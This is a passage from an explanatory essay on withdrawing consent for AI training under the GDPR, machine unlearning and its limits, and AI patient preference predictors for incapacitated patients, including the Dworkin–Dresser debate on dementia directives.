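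Permission to act needs particular care because revoking it doesn't undo what the twin has already done. If Maya withdraws permission on Friday, the twin stops making promises, but her clients still expect her to keep the ones it made on Thursday. Maya therefore needs to confirm each such promise before the twin makes it.

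## Withdrawing consent under the GDPR after a model has been trained

Like revoking a twin's permission to act, withdrawing permission for training doesn't undo what has already happened. It can stop a company from using someone's data again, but the company may already have a model trained on it. The person's options under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, depend largely on the legal ground the company relied on to use the data.

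### Withdrawing consent and objecting

Article 7 of the GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time and requires companies to make withdrawing it as easy as giving it. But if a company had valid consent when it trained a model in March, a withdrawal in June doesn't make the March training unlawful. Under Article 17, the person can ask the company to erase the data, and the company generally has to do so unless it has another legal ground for keeping it.

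Consent is one of six legal grounds for processing personal data under Article 6. A company can instead rely on legitimate interests, which doesn't require people's permission. It has to identify a specific interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and check that people's own interests and rights don't outweigh it. The person then has no consent to withdraw, but can object under Article 21.

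An objection is usually weaker than a withdrawal of consent. According to ilsoftware.it's *GDPR, l'UE apre all'AI senza consenso*, the person has to object on grounds relating to their particular situation, and the company can continue if it demonstrates compelling grounds that override theirs. But if the person objects to direct marketing, the company has to stop.

| | Consent | Legitimate interests |
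|---|---|---|
| If the person does nothing | The company can't use the data | The company can use the data |
| How the person stops it | By withdrawing, without giving a reason | By objecting, on grounds relating to their situation |
| Whether the company can refuse | No, though another legal ground may let it keep some data | Yes, if it has compelling grounds that override the person's |

A company that relies on legitimate interests doesn't claim that anyone agreed to its use of their data. A person who keeps posting after reading its notice hasn't renewed their consent, because they never gave any. The right to object may give much the same control as consent to someone who reads the notice and acts on it, but everyone else's data goes into training without their having decided anything.

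### Whether a model still contains someone's data

Erasure is harder to apply to a trained model because it isn't obvious that the model contains anyone's data. In 2024, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which helps keep national regulators' decisions consistent, to clarify this. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous.

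A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain such data by querying the model, even by accident. Regulators assess this case by case, considering every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They rely partly on the company's records of how it limited the data it collected and tested the model against attacks.

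A request for erasure could in principle extend to a model's weights if the model isn't anonymous, because it then still holds personal data. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model itself, so a person who withdraws consent has no claim over it under that law, even though they may have influenced it. Suppose a company trains a model on ten thousand complaint letters and it learns to apologise more readily. If nobody could recover any letter from the model, it might count as anonymous, although every letter helped to shape it. That is a reasonable boundary for a privacy law, but the reach question is broader, because it covers everything the system learned from a person.

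The opinion also accepts that legitimate interests can sometimes justify training. Regulators should consider what people could reasonably expect, which depends on their relationship with the company, the privacy settings where they posted, and whether they know that their data is online. A company can improve its case by adding protections beyond those the law requires.

According to the EDPB, if a company trains a model on personal data unlawfully but then makes the model truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not make it unlawful to use the model. Regulators can still take action over the breach. If that is the position after unlawful training, someone who withdraws consent after lawful training can hardly expect the law to require the company to delete an anonymous model.

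When the model does retain personal data, the EDPB expects any other company that deploys the model to have checked how the developer obtained the data. The riskier the new use, the more thorough the check should be.

### The proposed change to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding Article 88c to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The article would have confirmed that companies may rely on legitimate interests as a legal ground for developing and operating AI, unless another law requires consent. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the safeguards included an "unconditional right to object". That would have made an objection about as strong as withdrawing consent.

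The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Its version, Article 88 bis, refers instead to the ordinary right to object in Article 21. ilsoftware.it reports that the Council's text also makes clear that developing AI isn't a legitimate interest by itself, so a company would still have to justify its specific purpose. None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and must then negotiate with the Council.

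Supporters see the change mainly as a clarification. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) calls it a gain because uncertainty about the legal ground has held back European developers. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, fears that companies would treat the article as a presumption that large-scale reuse is lawful, which would marginalise consent and make the right to object ineffective. The privacy group noyb goes further, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, and claims that the Council's text presumes that the company's interest prevails. This claim seems too strong, because the company would still have to justify its purpose.

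European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* makes the narrower and more convincing objection that the provision covers both the development and the "operation" of AI. The same rule would therefore apply to old posts in a training set and to what people type into an assistant today, although people's expectations and risks differ between the two. A general endorsement of AI could also influence how a regulator weighs the company's interest against theirs, even though the three-part test formally stays the same.

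### Meta's public posts and Anthropic's chats

In 2024, Meta planned to train its AI on Europeans' public posts, but paused at the Irish regulator's request. In April 2025, it announced that it would go ahead, with legitimate interests as its legal basis, and it began on 27 May. Anthropic changed its consumer terms later that year. Until then, it had not trained on consumer chats by default.

| | Meta in the EU, 2025 | Anthropic's consumer accounts, 2025 |
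|---|---|---|
| Data | Adults' public posts and comments, and their questions to Meta AI | New or resumed chats and coding sessions on free and paid individual plans |
| Default | Included unless the person objects | A switch already set to allow training, shown when users reviewed the new terms |
| Means of refusal | An online objection form | The same switch, which users can change later in the settings |
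| Retention | As long as Meta considers the training data necessary, with no fixed limit | Five years if the user allows training, and the previous 30-day period if not |
| Models already trained | An objection applies from then on | The data stays in existing models and in training that has already begun |

Meta sent notices with a link to the form and promised to honour every objection, which is more than Article 21 requires. A user who objected on 20 May could keep fifteen years of public posts out of the first round of training, but one who objected in June could affect only later rounds. Neither could fully control what Meta learned about them, because a friend who hadn't objected might have mentioned them in a public post.

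A German consumer organisation asked a court in Cologne to stop the training before it started. The court refused on 23 May, partly because people could object or make their posts private. This was an urgent ruling, made without a full trial. The court assumed people would see the notice in time, which is less likely for someone who hasn't opened Facebook since 2015.

Anthropic asked its existing users to choose by 8 October 2025, after extending an earlier deadline. The switch was easier to use than Meta's form, but it was on by default. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in a 2019 cookie case that a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent, so a European who pressed "Accept" without noticing the switch would not clearly have consented to training. If Anthropic relied on legitimate interests instead, the switch would be a convenient way to object, but leaving it on wouldn't show agreement.

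Turning the setting off also keeps a user's stored chats out of future training, and deleting a single chat excludes that chat. This matters because of the five-year retention period. A chat from late 2025 could help train a model in 2029 if the user forgets about the setting, but the user can prevent this at any time before then.

### One withdrawal and four copies

Suppose Ines tells an assistant that she plans to leave her job. The assistant saves this as a memory, and the provider keeps the chat. The provider also updates a per-user embedding, a list of numbers that steers the assistant's answers towards her tastes, and later uses her chat to train the model that all users share. Six months later, Ines withdraws her consent and asks the provider to delete everything.

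| Copy | What removes it | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | Deleting the entry | The chat it came from |
| Chat log | Deleting the record and, in time, its backups | An extract in a training dataset |
| Per-user embedding | Deleting Ines's numbers | Changes that her data made to the shared model |
| Pooled weights | Retraining without her data, or approximate unlearning | Anything that approximate unlearning fails to remove |

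Deletion works for the first three. If Ines wants to remove only the fact about her job, the embedding is harder to correct than the memory, because no single number in it represents "planning to leave". The provider would have to recalculate her embedding from the rest of her data, which is easy only if it has kept that data.

If the provider has removed names from the training dataset, outsiders will find it harder to identify Ines, but the provider may also be unable to find her chat. Keeping a protected code that links each extract to an account would let the provider find it, but would weaken privacy somewhat. The provider could then check for withdrawals immediately before each training run, when a chat is still very easy to leave out.

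Ines's chat may have left nothing recoverable in the pooled weights, although models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and repeat them. The provider can block answers that mention her plans, but ilsoftware.it points out that such a filter lowers the risk of disclosure without removing the information from the model.

### How machine unlearning works

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The strictest version, exact unlearning, should produce a model that is statistically indistinguishable from one trained without that data. Retraining from scratch achieves this, but a large model requires an enormous amount of computation for every request or batch of requests.

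Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) proposed a faster method in *Machine Unlearning*. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains a small model on each and combines the models' predictions. The developer trains each model in stages and saves a copy after every stage. To remove the influence of Ines's data, the developer retrains only the model trained on it, starting from the last copy saved before her data was used. In tests on several datasets, this was between about 1.4 and 4.6 times as fast as full retraining.

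The saving shrinks as more people withdraw. If K requests fall at random across S equal shards, and the developer handles them together, the expected share of shards that need retraining is:

share = 1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

With 20 shards, one request affects 5% of them, 20 requests affect about 64%, and 100 requests affect more than 99%. A service with millions of users could easily receive 100 in a day. Adding shards helps, but each model then learns from less data. This is a serious drawback for language models that owe much of their ability to training on all the data together.

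Most work on large language models therefore uses approximate unlearning, which adjusts the finished model. One simple method trains it to minimise this quantity:

loss = error on data to keep − γ × error on data to forget

Ordinary training reduces the model's error on Ines's chat. Here the minus sign reverses that, so the model becomes worse at predicting her words, while the first term is meant to preserve its other abilities. The coefficient γ (gamma) sets the balance between the two. The model retains too much from her chat if γ is too low, and may lose unrelated abilities if it is too high.

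It is harder to tell whether the model has lost the information or only stopped producing it. *MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested how well eight unlearning methods removed news articles and the Harry Potter books from models with seven billion weights. Most methods reduced the models' ability to repeat the text or answer questions about it. But only one avoided severe privacy leakage. With the others, outsiders could often still work out which texts had been in the training data. The methods also tended to damage the models' general abilities, and worked poorly when removal requests came one after another.

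Information that a model seems to have forgotten can also return. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, 2024) took models that had undergone unlearning and stored them at lower numerical precision, a routine way to make models cheaper to run. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve the model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before this compression and 83% after it. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding them undid much of it.

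In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had been made to unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on others that couldn't be guessed from the first group. For facts learned in the original training, the retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning.

These results date from 2024, and newer methods may do better. Both kinds of recovery also require access to the model's weights, which a company can deny to outsiders. The researchers tried to remove books or large groups of facts, whereas one chat affects a model much less. That should make the chat easier to remove, but it also makes the removal harder to check, because someone would have to train another model without Ines's data for comparison.

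For now, a company can more easily promise to leave Ines's data out of its next model than to remove it from its current one. Companies replace models often, so leaving her data out of every new training run would eventually remove its direct effect from the models in use. Some indirect influence could remain if the company trains a new model on answers that an older one generated.

### When data has passed to other services

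Ines may also have asked an agent to look for vacancies, and the agent may have shared her plans with a recruitment site and put interviews in her calendar. Deleting the assistant's copy of this information doesn't delete the copies on the recruitment site and in her calendar. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a company that erases data to inform everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Ines can ask the company who received her data.

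This rule assumes that the company can name them. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 30 experts considered how responsibility is divided when agents work together. One agent may combine a model, plugins, a search system, stored memory and sub-agents that different organisations built or run. The person supervising it may see only the final result, while another organisation holds the logs that show where the data went.

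Better logs would make withdrawal easier to carry out, but a detailed record of everything an agent did is itself a form of surveillance. Jenkins and colleagues call this a traceability paradox. The measures they suggest include limiting who can read such records and keeping routine interactions for a different length of time from evidence that regulators need. For withdrawal, the agent could record whom it told and when, without recording what it said. The recruitment site would then receive Ines's deletion request without the log containing a second copy of her plans.

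Parts of the Digital Omnibus could make this tracing harder. European Law Blog notes that the Council's version of the AI article covers third parties' interests as well as those of the company holding the data, so a platform that licenses its users' posts to a developer could rely on it. The Council also wants to clarify when pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, counts as personal. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the same records could be personal data for the organisation that made them but not for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone. That recipient would have no duty under the GDPR to act on a withdrawal.

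The proposed rules may also make it harder for people to learn what data a company holds about them. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a European Trade Union Institute study of four earlier workplace cases. In one, Uber drivers used their right of access to find out how the company's systems affected their work, and in 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to disclose more. The researchers argue that under the proposed rules, an employer could resist such a request by claiming that the worker wanted evidence for a dispute.

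### What low use of a right means

A company might answer that few people would use better controls. Biobanks' dynamic-consent platforms could provide evidence, but a low rate of change wouldn't by itself show how many people wanted to change their choices. Suppose 200 of a platform's 10,000 participants, or 2%, change a choice in a year. The platform works well if only 250 wanted to, but badly if 2,000 wanted to and most didn't know how or kept putting it off.

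Reminders can greatly change the withdrawal rate. Nearly half of PRISM-X's participants edited their old statements when invited to, though that doesn't predict how many people would withdraw data. A biobank could get a better estimate by showing a random sample of participants their current choices and comparing how often they change them with how often everyone else does.

People may also leave a right unused until something worries them. Since 2018, England's health service has let patients opt out of sharing their records for research and planning. More than a million people opted out in June 2021, after the government announced a plan to collect data from family doctors, and the government postponed the plan. The number of opt-outs gave the government a reason to reconsider, so patients who never opted out benefited too.

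So a small number of withdrawals doesn't show that the right is worthless or that everyone else agrees. The number is better evidence when people know they can refuse and refusing takes little effort. The Commission's proposal would have made it easier to refuse cookies by letting people set their choice once in the browser and requiring websites to respect it for at least six months. The Council rejected this, though it wants to stop websites from asking again for four months after someone has answered. A single setting for AI training would face similar resistance, but it would spare people from finding a separate form or switch at every company that holds their data.

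## Patients who can no longer decide: the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor

A right to withdraw protects only people who can still use it. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, who can't. A cardiac arrest deprived her brain of oxygen, and six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the treatment to continue.

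S can't renew or revise any agreement, so continuous consent can't justify a decision about her. Someone else has to decide, and AI might help them work out what she would have wanted.

### Substituted judgement

Under substituted judgement, a surrogate, often a relative, tries to choose what the patient would choose if they still could. The main alternative is to decide in the patient's best interests, which *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes as choosing whatever most promotes their overall wellbeing. An advance directive, a statement of the treatment a person would want, can guide the surrogate. But most people never write one, and those that exist often don't cover the situation that arises.

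Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient whether a surrogate chose correctly, so they ask people who still have capacity what they would want in hypothetical cases, such as a coma after a stroke, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Starke and Jox (2024) write in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* that surrogates predict correctly less than 70% of the time.

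Surrogates get nearly a third of the answers wrong, but guessing at random between accepting and refusing a treatment would get half wrong, so *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes too far when it claims that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. Their errors are still serious, because more than 90% of the scenarios in the review involved treatment needed to save or sustain the patient's life.

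Talking beforehand seems to help surrogates predict what a patient would want. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* compares studies that used scenarios of cognitive impairment and reports that surrogates' median accuracy was 71%. In one study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had already discussed the patient's preferences were 29% more accurate on average, though families who discuss preferences may also know each other better. In another, surrogates who listened to the patient discuss their values with a researcher predicted more accurately than those who didn't.

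### From similar people to the person's own writing

Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a Patient Preference Predictor in 2014, though *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007. They proposed surveying a large sample of people about hypothetical treatments and recording characteristics such as age, education and religion. A statistical model would then estimate the preferences of a patient with similar characteristics. If most young women like S would refuse long-term tube feeding, the model would predict that she would refuse it too.

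Critics objected that this prediction ignores the patient's own values and reasons. Group patterns can also have troubling causes. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A model that used ethnicity could apply that pattern to a patient who doesn't share the mistrust.

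Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, therefore proposed the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4. They would fine-tune a language model on material from or about one person, producing what they call a "digital psychological twin". They consider several sources:

| Source | Why it might help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, blogs, social media and past treatment decisions | Shows values the person expressed without being asked | People often present an edited version of themselves online |
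| Answers to questions about hypothetical treatments | Addresses the decision directly | People may choose differently when the illness is real |
| Experiments in which the person trades one outcome for another | May show values they can't easily describe | Takes time, and needs to happen before they lose capacity |
| Answers from relatives after the person loses capacity | Fills gaps in the record | Brings back the errors of human surrogates |

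Developers could also start with a model trained on population surveys and then fine-tune it on the individual's own data. They could give medical material more weight than, for example, shopping history by training on it for more epochs (complete passes through the data). They would leave out anything the person had asked them to exclude, such as ten-year-old social media posts.

The P4 would estimate which treatment the patient would want, how they would want others to decide for them, and how strong and certain these preferences were. The second estimate matters because some people care more about involving their family than about getting the most accurate prediction. Relatives and doctors would treat the output as evidence and remain responsible for the decision.

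Ideally, the patient would have agreed to all this in advance. If they hadn't, a surrogate might agree for them, or developers might use only public information. Earp and colleagues also list going ahead without consent and not going ahead at all, but they don't choose between these options.

### What researchers have tested

Nobody has yet completed and formally tested a P4 of the kind they proposed. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, say they are still working on a prototype. In October 2025, *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* reported that no hospital had deployed an AI surrogate.

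The closest thing to a working predictor uses simpler machine learning. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes models that predicted whether 1,811 Swiss survey participants would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best reached 70.6% accuracy. Starke and Jox, who had criticised the P4, helped develop the models.

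A result of 70.6% is hard to judge without knowing how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 70 of 100 people want it, a rule that always predicts "yes" is right 70% of the time but wrong about all 30 who would refuse. A predictor meant to protect individual wishes should be tested separately on people who disagree with the majority.

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the proposed technology with ACPAgent, which uses GPT-4o. Fifteen people aged over 40 told ACPAgent their goals for care and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then decided whether they would want resuscitation in five scenarios, ranging from a treatable illness to having only weeks to live. After each decision, they saw ACPAgent's recommendation and its reasons, and could correct it before the next scenario. The researchers put this information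 in the prompt rather than fine-tuning the model.

Participants agreed with 65 of the 75 recommendations (86.7%). But in nine of those cases, ACPAgent had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen, and they accepted the recommendation after reading the reasons. It therefore matched their original choices only 56 times (75%). The higher figure measures how acceptable the recommendations were, and includes cases in which the system may have persuaded participants.

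In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues also find Park and colleagues' interview-based twins encouraging, and suggest that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But that figure is adjusted for people's own inconsistency. Without the adjustment, the twins' accuracy was about 69%, and they were tested on survey questions about social attitudes, not decisions about life support.

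Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that those twins had the interview transcript in their prompt, whereas a P4 would be fine-tuned on the person's writing. She thinks this would almost certainly make a P4 less accurate than the twins. She may be right, but people in PRISM-X liked the fine-tuned models more than the prompted ones. Neither result shows which method would better predict a medical decision.

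### The population's view in the patient's words

Starke and Jox warn that a fine-tuned model may fall back on views that were common in its original training data, and express them in phrases the patient used. Suppose S often wrote about hiking and never about illness. The model could learn her sense of humour from her emails but base its answer about tube feeding on what strangers wrote. Her parents might believe the answer because it sounds like her.

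Earp and colleagues reply that this is a technical problem. Developers can choose how many layers of the model to adjust and how long to train it, which affects how much the person's data outweighs the original training. They quote another researcher's advice to "build them and find out". Testing is the right response, but an average score could hide the problem, because a model that repeats majority opinion will be right about most people. A neutral style would also help, since families don't need an imitation of the patient to learn what the evidence suggests.

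Some critics think that even a perfectly accurate prediction would fail to respect autonomy. Starke and Jox argue that respecting someone's autonomy means understanding the reasons behind their preferences, which only another autonomous agent can fully do. Marchegiani reports a related argument by Annoni that a preference carries authority when the patient expressed it through an act of self-determination; a person may be inclined to refuse treatment without ever having decided to refuse it.

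In reply, Earp and colleagues compare the P4 with a human surrogate. If a man tells his daughter that he would refuse a ventilator but doesn't explain why, we would still expect her to report his wish. It seems unfair to demand that a machine understand more than she does. They add that a P4 could offer reasons for people to check, such as a 1990 email in which the patient said he would never want to live unable to communicate.

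The comparison with the daughter is a better reply to the demand for understanding than to Annoni's objection. She is passing on something her father said, whereas a P4 may infer a preference he never stated. That inference can be good evidence, which is useful when nobody can ask the patient, but it can't have the authority of a decision the patient made.

Starke and Jox also doubt that the P4 would remain advisory. Once hospitals believed it was more accurate than relatives, a daughter who disagreed with it might find it very hard to say so. Earp and colleagues would let families ignore its output unless the patient had wanted them to use it. They would start with small trials that measured pressure to defer to the P4. They also hope that disagreeing with it would help relatives notice when their own needs were influencing them. This might happen, but in a conflict like the one between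 S's husband and parents, whichever side the P4 supported would gain a powerful argument.

### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani argues that a P4 is either unnecessary or unhelpful. If the patient's records clearly show what they wanted, the family and doctors can read those records. Otherwise, the model can only produce a plausible guess based on patterns from other people, and that guess may mislead a family who think the answer came from the patient.

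Her example is Alice, who has severe brain damage after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. In one version, Alice wrote to a close friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed and "hooked to a machine". A P4 might correctly report that she would refuse life support, but the message is better evidence because it shows when she wrote it, who she was writing to and how seriously they were talking. Fine-tuning would obscure these details.

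In another version, Alice spent most of her life in a church that considered it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often repeated this view. Recently she told a friend that she had begun to doubt it, but she kept repeating it to her family because she feared their judgement. Marchegiani expects a P4 to reproduce the view she expressed more often. This is the same problem as averaging old clicks with a new request, except that Alice can no longer correct the prediction by repeating her doubts.

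Training more heavily on important messages wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose Alice's archive contains 200 messages that support the church's view and five that question it. If developers train on the five ten times as often, those messages still count as only 50 against 200. Developers could increase the weight further, but they would first have to know which five messages mattered, and if they knew that, they could show those messages to the family.

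Marchegiani proposes to do this with a Patient Preference Retriever. It would search the person's records by meaning and return their exact words for and against a treatment, with dates, context and links to the originals. The family would judge whether Alice's doubts were a real change of mind. Search can also miss things, but gaps are easier to suspect in a short list of quotations than in a confident answer.

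The dilemma is persuasive when the evidence is either decisive or absent, but much of what we know about people is neither. A hundred remarks about independence, illness and family might together suggest a preference that no single remark states. A friend could draw a reasonable conclusion from them, and a model might too. With the retriever, relatives would have to draw that conclusion themselves, and their predictions are often wrong. Researchers could compare the two approaches by giving some surrogates a prediction and others the quotations, then checking both groups' judgments against choices that people had recorded while they had capacity.

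Retrieval also exposes more of the patient's private life. A search for Alice's views on life support might reveal an affair, or something a friend told her in confidence. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial reviewer bound by confidentiality could read the results first. A P4 would usually reveal less, though partly because nobody could tell where its answer came from.

### Checking the predictor in advance

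Much of this uncertainty would disappear if people examined their own predictor while they still could. In *Beyond presumed autonomy*, Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya propose a P4-assisted living will, in which people would formally consent to using a P4 while they had capacity, then confirm that the resulting living will matched their values. Other researchers have suggested using a P4 to draft a directive for the person to edit.

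This largely answers Annoni, because approving the document is an act of self-determination. It also restores what continuous consent needs, at least for a time, because the person knows what the system has inferred, can correct it, and can check whether the correction changes the system's predictions. If Alice's draft said that she opposed withdrawing life support, she could delete the sentence, explain her doubts, and keep the document from her family.

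Approval is less reassuring if the draft influences the person who checks it. ACPAgent's recommendation differed from participants' own choices 19 times, and they came to accept it in nine of those cases. Some may have learned something useful from its reasons, and others may have deferred to a fluent argument. The change was visible because they had recorded their own answers first. A living will could also include the answers a person gave before seeing the draft, so that a doctor could later see which views came from the person and which they adopted from the draft.

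A check also goes out of date. Sim and colleagues note that advance care planning often becomes a single piece of paperwork, and that many people don't know they can update it. Reviewing the predictor after a serious diagnosis, a bereavement or a change of faith would catch more changes in a person's values than a fixed annual reminder, but both work only while the person still has capacity.

Starting early is also difficult. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) showed older adults stories about household AI agents. Healthy participants worried that using one might make dementia more likely, yet they wanted an agent that already knew them well if their memory began to fail. Participants with memory problems suggested that such an agent could speak up for their needs when they no longer could. Someone who waits until their memory begins to fail may have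 too little time to teach the agent or check what it has learned.

Starke and Jox would rather put the effort into advance care planning between people, and cite evidence that it makes surrogates more accurate. Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that planning makes care more consistent with patients' goals. Both findings can be true, because a surrogate may know what the patient wanted and still have difficulty getting it in a hospital. In that case, a more accurate predictor might also make little difference.

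### Dworkin and Dresser on a contented patient

Even a directive that a person wrote carefully and checked often can conflict with how they later seem to feel. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as remarkably happy. She enjoyed music, painting and peanut-butter sandwiches. Dworkin imagines that, years earlier, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

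Dworkin argues that doctors who respect Margo's autonomy should follow her directive. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich or avoiding pain, from critical interests in living a life one believes is good. People may care about staying independent or how their children will remember them, and these concerns extend to how their lives end. For Dworkin, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own values. Margo could do that when she signed the directive. If she can no longer connect her wishes to a view of her life as a whole, her present pleasure doesn't override that decision.

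Dworkin supports this with the case of a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions but begs for one while temporarily deranged. If we know that he will recover and be appalled that doctors gave him blood, Dworkin thinks giving it would violate his autonomy, because the plea doesn't come from the capacity that autonomy protects. He also doesn't think kindness clearly favours treating Margo. If her critical interests survive, a longer life with dementia may be worse for her overall, even though she enjoys each day. He accepts that we might have other reasons to save a happy woman, and might find it unforgivable not to, but insists that saving her would override her autonomy.

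The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubts that most people see their lives as a story that has to end in the right way. Many adapt to what happens, so Dworkin's account may give a few people's ideals too much authority over everyone's care.

She also points out that people often write directives with little information. A doctor proposing surgery must explain the likely consequences, but someone can refuse all future treatment without learning what dementia is like. Margo may have imagined constant misery. If she was wrong, she can no longer recognise the mistake and change her mind, as a patient with capacity could, so she remains bound by it.

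Dresser's most radical argument is that the earlier Margo may have no special right to decide for the present one. If psychological continuity, such as memories and intentions, makes someone the same person over time, severe dementia may leave too little of it for the two to be the same person. Even if they are, the present Margo would die if doctors withheld the antibiotics. Dresser thinks society has a duty to protect patients who can still enjoy their lives, and that their present interests should limit what a directive can require.

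The argument from identity has implausible consequences. If present Margo were a different person, it would be unclear why she should keep earlier Margo's savings, or why her family should have any special responsibility for her. Dresser's point about information is harder for Dworkin to answer because it relies on his own view that autonomy lets people shape their lives by their values. A decision based on a false picture of dementia may not do that. Dresser's point is weaker when the person had nursed a contented parent through dementia before signing the directive, because she refused treatment knowing that she might be happy.

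The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between them in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She argues that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, not merely want them, even when they can't plan or remember their whole lives. A patient may take pride in helping others and feel that she would be wrong to stop caring about it. On this view, her present values can have authority even if she has no overall life plan, though she may need help to act on them.

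The P4's design favours Dworkin's view, because it is meant to predict what patients preferred when they were last autonomous. Margo's present behaviour would not change that prediction, however happy she seems. Earp and colleagues say doctors should also ask about incapacitated patients' current attitudes, both as clues to their earlier preferences and because they may matter in their own right. But they don't say how much these attitudes should count against the prediction.

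### How often people change their minds

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim, which found that most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed stable over time and when their health changed. About 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably.

This supports following directives as a general rule, but an old directive may be wrong for a large minority of people. If those changes affected the treatment in question, a predictor that perfectly reproduced everyone's earlier choice would still be wrong about the later wishes of three in ten. A doctor also can't tell from an average whether Margo would have been one of them.

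People may be especially bad at imagining life with a disability. A Harvard Gazette interview (2025) gives the example of a young person who says they wouldn't want to live if they lost their legs. Yet according to the interview, some people report a better quality of life a year after a severe spinal injury than before it. This supports Dresser's worry about uninformed directives. But someone with a spinal injury can usually compare their new life with what they expected and say that they were wrong. Margo's contentment shows that she enjoys her days, but it can't show that she has reconsidered the values behind her directive.

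### Smiles, refusals and distress

A smile shouldn't by itself count as revising an earlier choice, because someone can smile at a visitor without deciding anything about antibiotics. Margo's smile still matters as evidence that her life is going well for her now. A doctor who treats her for that reason should say that her present happiness outweighs her directive. Saying that she has changed her mind would present the doctor's ethical decision as hers.

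Refusals come closer to revision, but often have more than one possible meaning. A patient who pulls away from a drip may be refusing the treatment, the pain of the needle or the stranger holding it. Earp and colleagues say that a morbid fear of needles shouldn't lead a P4 to predict that someone would reject treatment that fits their deeper values. That is sensible for a prediction, but when a frightened patient is resisting now, staff might have to restrain her, which would harm her whatever she once believed.

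Staff can learn more about a refusal by changing one thing at a time. They might offer a tablet instead of an injection, ask a familiar carer to help, or return an hour later. If the patient then accepts, she was probably objecting to how the treatment was offered. If she repeatedly refuses it from different people and in different forms, her refusal begins to look like a choice about the treatment itself. Her refusal counts for more if she can give even a simple reason that fits what she still cares about.

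Distress is harder to interpret because it shows that something is wrong without showing what. Staff should first look for pain, fear or confusion that they can relieve. Lasting distress caused by the treatment itself is a strong reason to stop it, even if the patient asked for every possible treatment in an earlier directive. She may not have revised the directive, but she probably didn't imagine this distress when she wrote it.

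If doctors give Margo antibiotics, they can still follow her directive the next time she becomes seriously ill, whereas withholding treatment may end any chance to learn more. This favours treatment when nobody knows whether the directive was informed, or whether it covers someone who seems happy. But a doctor who reasoned this way every time she fell ill would never follow the directive, and Margo could live for years in the condition she had tried to avoid.

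A living will could include a question about this conflict: "If you seem happy with dementia, should doctors follow this document or treat you?" The person could first meet people with dementia and their carers, then give different answers for contentment, repeated refusal and distress. Dresser could still object that nobody can fully know in advance what they are giving up. But a doctor could no longer assume that the person had failed to imagine being happy with dementia.

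## AI versions of the dead

Unlike Margo, who could still smile or pull away from a drip, a dead person gives no signals at all. Yet software can keep producing words in their name for as long as somebody pays to run it.

### Who makes a ghost, and what it can do

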